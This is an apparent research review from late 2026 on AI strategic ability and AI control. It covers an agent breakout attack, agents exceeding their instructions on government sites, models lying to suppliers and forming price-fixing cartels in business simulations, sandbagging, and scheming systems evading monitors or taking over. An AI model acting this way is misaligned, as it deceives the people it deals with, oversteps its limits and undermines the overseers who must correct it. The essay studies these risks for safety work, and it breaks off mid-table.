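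The attack also shows the limits of relying on an AI system's poor strategy to keep it under control. The agents got out mainly through technical skill, and their misjudgement of the scorer gave them a reason to attack and did nothing to keep them in. Lee's case for control is weakest for this kind of system.

Cotra thought that within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She feared such an operation could bring in more capable models and eventually take control of the company. She called the attack a major warning shot and wasn't sure there would be another as clear before it was too late.

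### What people did with the warning

Warnings from smaller incidents had not prevented the July attack. The Decoder reports that in May METR had described 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The July attack was much harder to ignore, and by 23 July members of the House of Representatives had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September a Democratic and a Republican representative introduced another bill that would set security standards for AI agents, according to Sabin (2026) in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.

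OpenAI also paused development twice, first in July and again in late September, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. By then OpenAI was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. A research model had also gained limited internet access in September. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used it to test its defences and fix the flaws it found, then resumed training on 1 October.

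In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for cooperation on the pace of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also backed a coordinated slowdown (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). President Trump disagreed, saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

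The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, while senators disagreed over whether a slowdown would give China the lead. A legal group had just sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

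These responses give the warning thesis some support. A visible failure led a leading company to stop training, at least briefly, and its rivals' heads to discuss slowing down. But the agents had continued to cause trouble after July, and OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models within two weeks of the September pause, which is closer to repairing a system and carrying on than to giving up the pursuit of more advanced models.

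Much of the response was also better control, including tighter restrictions on internet access and closer monitoring. A failure can persuade people to restrain the next system, so control and warnings are not simply alternatives. However, researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

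OpenAI's own review also found many more cases, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Many failures can evidently remain unknown to the public until a company looks for and discloses them. After METR's report, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and called for companies to be legally required to report them. Such a requirement would partly answer Kulveit's objection, because people could learn from failures that control had stopped.

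Congress had more reason to act after the midterm elections on 3 November, which gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. House members from both parties formed a group that plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent oversight of AI, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. As of 1 December, her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

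## 2025 to 2026: How well AI systems plan and judge, compared with how well they build

By 2026 researchers could partly test Lee's prediction that AI would become a good engineer before it became a good strategist. They can measure engineering fairly directly, because a program can often check the work. Nobody has a comparable measure of strategy, but some tests cover parts of it by having AI systems direct a research project, run a business, learn a new game, forecast events or try to change people's minds.

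### Measuring engineering

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures engineering by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. For each system they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% *time horizon* is the length at which that chance is one half. A curve of this kind has the form

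*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a system with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the system spends on it. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

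METR gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR changed its set of tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change is too small to explain the increase. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true horizons of Mythos Preview and the strongest models since then are unknown.

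The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The measure therefore suits engineering well but provides almost no evidence about strategy.

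Even in engineering, a quick check can make an AI system's work look better than it is. In March, METR (2026) described an attempt to have Claude Opus 4.6 recreate two popular card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken. The researcher's general impression was that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, and that a first look is a better guide to the quality of a person's work.

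### Directing a research project

Research involves building, such as writing code and running experiments, but it also takes planning and judgement to choose what to try, decide whether the results are convincing and abandon ideas that fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do all of this. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' authors knew the subject well enough to judge the results.

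One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resemble the data it is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented AI chips, full web access and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

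| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-change paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. The researchers' colleagues had expected worse. In a survey before the main runs, 9 of the 11 who answered the question thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

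The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, who found them reasonable and interesting. The agents did worse at deciding what to do with these hypotheses. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests, and then argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

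Both agents could also consult a separate AI reviewer. It never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started again. They gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had rated early drafts favourably. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they had been told to use the money and could check the balance at any time.

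Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the researchers who designed the test had publicly doubted that AI would soon start improving itself uncontrollably, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their choices. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

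The researchers repeated the data-change project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the failures recurred. This agent also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for testing its best idea. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app on its own. The contrast between that success and the failures in the data-change project fits Lee's prediction better than any other result from 2026, although stronger models have appeared since.

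OpenAI has data on many more projects, though it is reporting on its own products. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates had generally risen since January. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced.

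These figures suggest that agents still depend on people for direction, but are not a very good measure of judgement. An intervention might correct a disastrous choice or merely supply a missing file. Researchers may also prefer to do the planning themselves, and a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the cases where the outcome was unclear.

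### Running a business for a simulated year

Running a business requires repeated decisions whose effects build up over time. In Vending-Bench 2, a test created by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

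Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly eight times Claude's result. The gap is uncertain because the human figure is an estimate rather than an average from people who took the test.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a version in which agents competed with one another. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy street in San Francisco and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Rivals take customers from one another, so this figure isn't comparable with the results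 of agents that traded alone.

Some agents' plans relied on well-known business tricks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The model had probably read about many similar tricks, which is how Herd thought AI would acquire judgement. It could plan how to gain power over a rival, even though leading models had earned far less in this kind of business than Andon Labs thought possible.

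The score can also fall because a model behaves better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench but was more aligned than other recent Claude models. An honest model that refuses to join a cartel may earn less than an equally skilled dishonest one. A low balance is therefore ambiguous evidence of poor strategy, especially for a well-behaved model.

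### Learning unfamiliar games

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, a test of whether AI could improve at a difficult board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, in which players explore a wilderness and pursue objectives, partly because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The agents played the opening part of the game up to 30 times and could keep notes. Only the last fifth of their games counted, so they could use the others to experiment.

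The agents' scores hardly changed and stayed far below that of an experienced human player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The agents made tactical mistakes, such as chasing objectives while ignoring the creatures that wore them down. Before each game, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow a score twice as high as the worst. Yet the agents tried too few kinds of deck, much as the research agents settled on a method too early.

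The result did not last long. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, updated in the autumn, reports that since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human player on average and have occasionally equalled the best. Only 13 people completed the test for comparison. Models had also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games instead of two.

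Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's reports, notes that Astra scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used the card too, so finding it was a real achievement, but exploiting one weakness in the rules is easier than making a long series of good decisions. AI systems have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire. By October they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though they could barely win a few months earlier.

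Progress has been even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. In May, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept track of rules, objects and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, and built tools to help it play.

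Skill at these games is evidence that a system can make and revise a plan in an unfamiliar setting. But like Go, the games have fixed rules and quick results, so skill at them is much weaker evidence of long-term strategic ability.

A simulated international crisis is closer to strategy in the ordinary sense, because each decision depends on how an opponent will interpret it. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models in simulated nuclear crises and observed their choices, whereas earlier research had mostly theorised about them. Payne describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated, but a model can give a sophisticated argument for a decision that would be disastrous in practice. In 2021 he had argued that machines lack the emotions and bodily experience that shape human judgement about war, for better and worse. A simulation cannot settle whether this lack matters,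 because nobody knows how real leaders would have responded to the models' moves.

### When a low score misleads

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. The second scaffold used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers during a long task. Much of the difficulty behind the lower score was in keeping track of what Astra had done, but someone who saw only that score would have blamed bad planning.

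Epoch AI had similar trouble with its board game. GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points when the scaffold summarised the model's earlier work more often, while Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9 points. Independent auditors thought that the game was very well constructed but that the set-up limited the agents' ability to learn. These are examples of the problem Leike raised, that testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability.

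Developers can also hold a model back on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A scheming model could also choose to do badly, since people might restrain a poor planner less. Kirgis and colleagues checked their agents' records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. This makes the failures more believable, though a search for exaggerated success might not detect deliberate failure.

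A good score is therefore much more informative than a bad one. A system that forecasts well on questions whose answers nobody knows yet must be able to forecast, but one that forecasts badly may lack skill, have a poor scaffold or not be trying hard enough.

### Forecasting

A strategist has to judge what is likely to happen, and AI improved at this faster than one of the main forecasting organisations had projected. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that people still outperformed AI and projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached the level of the best human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. The Metaculus projection looks cautious, though not necessarily by a full year, because the two organisations use different questions and different forecasters.

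On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a virus and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

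The systems may have won without having better judgement than people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with one of these companies, argues that AI's judgement is generally still worse. People use judgement when analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do the analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, the company's agent read election results published in Amharic by Ethiopia's electoral board. Lee had allowed that extra thinking time might make up for having only ordinary intuition.

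The same essay compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, and the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter the Metaculus Cup. The Cup also covers only about four months. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that the best human forecasters were as good at telling 300 days ahead which events would happen as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. Barak and Edelman were right that every forecaster has a limit, but skill can evidently extend it a lot. Nobody has yet rigorously tested how far ahead AI systems can forecast, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

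Strategy also depends on conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if a firm cut its prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. It also reports that the experts consulted thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters, but expected gradual improvement.

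Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that a shop is more likely to close within a year if it cuts its prices. But the price cut may not be the cause, since failing shops are the most likely to cut prices. A shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices needs to know the effect of the cut itself. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the computer game Freeciv to test AI on such questions, because researchers can replay a saved game with only one decision changed.

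Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, during 2026. The essay lists this forecast among their misses. A system planning against its developers would need to forecast AI progress well, because its chances depend on how soon a more capable model will replace it.

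### Persuasion

The test evidence is clearest for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

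The researchers traced this advantage mainly to how fast AI can supply information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. An AI system may therefore be more persuasive than an expert without understanding people any better. This partly supports Lee's view of AI judgement, but an AI without those limits still has the advantage in persuasion.

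The experiments tested written conversations, not the long relationships in which people learn whom to trust. The listeners also weren't overseers who suspected the system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. That chatbot relied mostly on accurate information, and 95.7% of its claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold. People who know that a system may be trying to influence them probably have some protection, but they can't rely on catching it in a lie.

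### The profile in December 2026

AI systems only partly fit the profile Lee predicted. They are still better at carrying out a research project than at deciding which project is worth doing. But the leading systems are no longer poor strategists in general, since they forecast events a few months away about as well as the best human forecasters and argue more persuasively in writing than experts do. Their clearest remaining weakness is managing long, open-ended work, where they settle on an approach too soon and keep to it after it has failed.

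This narrower weakness helps control less than the one Lee described. A system that keeps following a failing plan is more likely to make mistakes that people can see. But Redwood Research thought persuasion was one of the few fields in which extreme skill could defeat control, and AI is already more persuasive than human experts. The evidence supports the claim that AI systems are weaker at strategy than at engineering, but gives much less support to the claim that their overseers can expect to outplan them.

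How long the gap will last depends on how large it is and how quickly strategy improves. METR has found that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different starting points. If horizons for engineering and strategy both double every *d* months, strategy will reach the present level of engineering after

*d* × log₂(engineering horizon / strategy horizon) months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) gives a recent doubling time of about four months. The table applies both rates to three hypothetical gaps.

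| Engineering horizon divided by strategy horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 16 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months |

A delay of less than two years seems plausible for the parts of strategy that researchers can score. The board game and ARC-AGI-3 results changed within a few months. Epoch AI thought focused training could improve play at such games, but that companies hadn't made it a priority. Research judgement could improve similarly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could train on their verdicts. They can't yet tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

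The calculation is least reliable for plans that take years. Measuring a horizon requires tasks that somebody can score, and these are also the easiest to train on, so the exponential trends come from the work where training is easiest. Slow feedback could keep AI's long-range planning behind its engineering for much longer than the table suggests. It could also mean that nobody notices an improvement until newer models have replaced the one that improved.

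## 2025 to 2026: Can a poor strategist help solve alignment?

A system that is better at carrying out research than directing it could still help make later systems safe. Supporters of control hope to restrain such a system, use it for alignment research, and use the results to build a successor they can trust. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith imagines AI that comes up with ideas for alignment research, criticises them, runs the experiments and interprets the results. He regards this as the most important use of AI for safety. This use requires a system good enough to do the research but unable to escape control and take over.

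### Able to help but unable to rebel

In October 2025 Joe Rogero, a critic of plans to automate alignment research, argued on LessWrong that developers are unlikely ever to have such a system. He was responding to Greenblatt's thought experiment about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. Rogero wrote that systems this capable, running as fast and in as many copies as today's language models, might already be able to take over the world.

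Rogero thought it unlikely that the system would have bad aims without realising it, as someone might hope, because all instructions contain conflicts that the system has to resolve. If its developers told it to ask a person whenever two goals conflict, it would hardly get anything done, since nearly every task involves some conflict. If they told it to ask only about important conflicts, it would have to judge which ones are important. A system with that kind of judgement would probably also notice where its own aims differ from its developers'. It would have plenty of opportunity to do so, because alignment research would involve spending the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems want and why.

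A less capable system might be safer, but Rogero doubted that it could solve alignment. He quoted a colleague who didn't know whether there is any range of ability in which AI can solve alignment but can neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that can. Even if the range exists, the colleague thought it would be too narrow for developers to hit with current tools. Rogero expected the leading companies to overshoot it as they competed to build more capable systems.

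Poor strategy can raise both ends of this range. A system that plans badly needs more skill of other kinds before it can rebel, which raises the upper end. If solving alignment also takes strategic judgement, the system needs to be more capable in general before it can help, which raises the lower end. The range widens only if rebelling depends on strategy more than alignment research does.

A reader of Rogero's post pointed to a fictional system that seems to fall within the range. Agent-3, an AI in the near-future scenario *AI 2027*, is misaligned but doesn't plot against its developers. Another reader guessed that it isn't aware or coherent enough to see that it has a reason to. But Agent-3 also fails to align its successor, partly because it can't tell success from failure, so the lack of insight that may keep it from plotting also makes it a poor alignment researcher.

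### What Greenblatt wanted from AI

Greenblatt replied that he doesn't normally count on misaligned systems being unaware of their aims, and hopes to get useful work out of them anyway. He agreed that developers could not hand all safety work to systems too weak to rebel, since a system given all that work would have the means to take over. But he thought controlled systems could do a great deal of research, which people could use to align somewhat more capable systems before handing the work to them.

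He also questioned whether those later systems had to be misaligned. He thought it reasonably likely that they would not scheme even after they understood their options, perhaps without any special effort by developers. He did consider scheming more likely in them than in weaker systems. Rogero answered that the plan assumes misalignment, because developers who already knew how to give a powerful system the right aims would not need AI to solve the problem for them.

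They disagreed partly about how much there is to solve. Rogero had in mind a system that pursues human values completely and would keep doing so however long it reflected on them. Greenblatt wanted a system that doesn't scheme and really tries to do what people intend, even on long tasks that they can't check. This is closer to what a company's directors want from a deputy, who must be honest, competent and willing to accept correction. They can appoint such a person without settling every question of ethics, and the deputy would then help them choose and train the next one.

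Rogero doubted that the smaller target was much easier. Nobody can engineer specific goals into either a weak or a powerful AI, and he suspected that learning to do it properly for one would mostly solve the problem for the other. He also thought that partial alignment makes a more capable system hardly any safer until the whole problem is very nearly solved. On that view, a controlled system could produce useful results for years without bringing people much closer to a system they could trust. Another reader compared alignment to an excavation. Enough labour will clear sand, but there may be rock underneath that takes a genius to break. Many competent AI researchers would help much more if the site is all sand.

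A system's skill at strategy affects whether one of Greenblatt's assumptions holds, though it can't settle how deep the problem goes. He assumed that AI could automate safety research without first becoming wildly superhuman in general. That would be false if some ability the work requires lagged far behind the rest, because by the time that ability was good enough, the others would be far beyond the human level. He thought such a lag unlikely, especially if developers worked on the weak abilities. Lee had predicted such a lag in strategy.

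### Research that people can and can't check

Whether the lag matters depends on how much of alignment research requires judgement. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". For example, researchers can test whether a training method makes a model lie less often by training a model that way and counting its lies, but they have no comparable test of whether the method will still work on a superintelligence.

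Carlsmith proposes that AI first do a huge amount of the research that people can check, and that people then use the results to help automate the rest safely. An AI that is good at engineering but has poor strategic judgement would suit the first stage well, because checkable research is largely engineering.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought that AI might still speed up the development of more powerful systems more than it speeds up alignment research. Work on capabilities has an objective final test in the revenue that AI earns and, later, in the world's output of chips and electricity, while alignment has only fallible human judgement. Developers can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment may be permanent. The reader concluded that work on capabilities may be easier to automate, and that no amount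 of effort could remove this risk.

Greenblatt has tried to put a number on the difference. According to *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, one of his estimates assumes that

safety speed-up = (capabilities speed-up)^0.6.

When AI makes capabilities research 3 times faster, safety research therefore goes about 1.9 times faster. When capabilities research goes 15 times faster, safety research goes about 5 times faster. Greenblatt expected safety to fall slightly further behind after that, though he was very unsure. The formula is a guess, but it shows how a modest disadvantage grows as AI improves.

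In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise a plan much like Carlsmith's first stage. Under this plan, developers build agents that can write code, design tests and run experiments on alignment, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such agents could still produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading assessment of a new system, leading developers to deploy a misaligned AI unintentionally. This could happen because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise.

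Their argument extends Wentworth's worry about slop to research that seems easy to check. Even if each experiment is sound, someone still has to decide whether a hundred of them together show that a system is safe, and no further experiment can confirm that decision. Carlsmith's first stage can give people much better evidence, but a system with poor judgement can't make the decision for them.

### Handing over early

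Some proposals from 2026 start from the premise that people can't check everything, and aim to find the safest point to stop trying. *Handoff* means letting AI systems decide strategic and research questions without waiting for people to check their decisions. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and his colleague Julian Stastny argue that if developers hand off these decisions, they should use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

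They think a hurried handoff is hugely risky and would much prefer to have more time. The roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen, written for a responsible company with a lead of one month to a year over its competitors, is similarly cautious. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* quotes their warning that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the roadmap. They recommend handoff because they expect the alternatives to be worse, for instance if a reckless competitor is about to build a superintelligence.

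Redwood Research prefers less capable systems mainly because it expects more capable ones to be more likely to scheme and harder to catch. Greenblatt and Stastny also think that extra capability would save little time, because people's preparations would take months however fast the AI worked, as in the earlier example of the 30-year research programme. They worry that companies might instead postpone the handoff and keep making their systems more capable, because handing decisions to AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful AI. A company might then end up deferring to its systems simply because its staff can no longer follow what is going on.

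The first systems to take over would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny hope they would be sound enough to make their successors wiser and more aligned, and that those successors would do the same in turn. If the first handoff goes well, Greenblatt and Stastny think the systems would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small lead over competitors, such as one month. They admit they don't know exactly how this improvement would work or how hard it would be to start.

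A system with good intentions and poor strategic judgement might not start it, because the system could build a misaligned successor by mistake, as Lee had warned. Greenblatt and Stastny think that if developers carry on much as they do now, somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that lack alignment, wisdom or competence than from schemers. If a developer is careful and has months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. Wentworth and Shlegeris had disagreed about which danger was greater, and Greenblatt and Stastny's view suggests that the answer depends partly on how careful the developer is.

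Control can't make full handoff safe, because people stop checking the most important decisions, but it can protect the research that prepares for handoff. The roadmap therefore has two thresholds: the lowest general ability at which AI could take over the work, and the highest at which people can still control AI and get useful work from it. If the first threshold is lower than the second, developers can keep control until they hand over. If it is higher, they have to pass through a period in which they have neither control nor a system fit to take over. Rogero's doubts amount to a claim that the first threshold is higher.

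Weak judgement makes that order more likely. If AI is comparatively bad at research that people can't check, developers must raise its general ability further before it can take over that research, and by then it may have made AI research enormously faster. Greenblatt and Stastny mention another way this could happen. The job might require learning from very little information as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that could do so could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might soon become superhuman at most things. They guess that the job doesn't require this, but they aren't confident.

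### Decades of work in three months

A LessWrong post from 2026 condenses the case for early handoff into a diagram and adds rough numbers. Suppose a careless competitor will have an AI capable of rapid self-improvement in three months. To deal with that safely, the responsible company might need between 25 and 125 years' worth of progress in machine learning, philosophy and other subjects. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the company's AI systems would have to speed up the work by a factor of between

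25 / 0.25 = 100 and 125 / 0.25 = 500.

The post's author thinks systems with human-level judgement could manage this. They would think about 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 people might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, and working day and night might add a factor of 3, making it 1,500 to 3,000 times faster in total. But if people have to understand and check the work, the author thinks it might go only about 10 times faster, even with good methods of oversight, which would produce two and a half years' worth of progress in three months. The author therefore concludes that the company would have to let the systems work unchecked.

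It might not have to let go of everything. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that if AI systems were trustworthy except at strategy, people could continue to make the strategic choices until later systems could take over those as well. This would be the natural way to use Lee's good engineer. The cost depends on how much of the work people keep. If a share *h* of the work goes at human speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

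1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

The table takes *s* to be 1,500, the lower of the two totals.

| Share of the work at human speed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 94 times |
| 0.1% | 600 times |

If people kept even 1% of the work, the company would fall just below the minimum speed it needs. Experiments that take a fixed time to run would also slow it, so the estimate of 1,500 is probably generous even for systems that work entirely alone. The post's author also doubts that this work divides neatly between weaker systems and people.

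All of this depends on the factor of 100 to 500, which the author says doesn't follow from anything. The true figure might be only 10, in which case people might be able to check the work. A company whose staff kept 5% of the work would then have twice the speed it needed, and a controlled system with poor strategic judgement could do nearly everything else. If the requirement were 100, the company would need systems with good judgement that it could trust.

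The author has other doubts. The leading company may not be responsible. The competitor may stumble, or governments may step in, so a company that hands over to a schemer in the first month gives up chances it would still have had in the sixth. The author also distrusts any strategy that depends on such a long chain of guesses, and wonders whether people would do better to follow simple rules, such as being open and not doing things they expect to cause a catastrophe.

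### Judgement without better scheming

If poor judgement prevents AI from taking over the work of safety research, developers could try to improve that judgement, but a system with better judgement might also be better at scheming. The diagram post responds to this concern by separating two groups of abilities. The first is *conceptual reasoning*, which is judgement on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as those in forecasting, philosophy and the direction of research. The post includes strategy in this group. The second group contains abilities that scheming also requires but safety research hardly uses, such as concealing one's reasoning, recognising tests and coordinating secretly with other copies of the system.

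This division weakens the link Lee made between poor strategy and easier control. A system could be bad at strategy and very good at hiding what it is doing. Its overseers would then get little help from it with their hardest problems, and would still have to guard against skilled deception.

The two groups overlap, since a better strategist can also think of better ways to mislead its developers. But the post argues that improving conceptual reasoning could still make people safer, because developers could then use smaller models. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's conceptual reasoning is 20 points below its general ability, its skill at scheming equals its general ability, and safety research needs a conceptual score of 100. Special training adds 15 points to conceptual reasoning, and a third of that gain carries over to scheming.

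| What developers do | General ability | Conceptual reasoning | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
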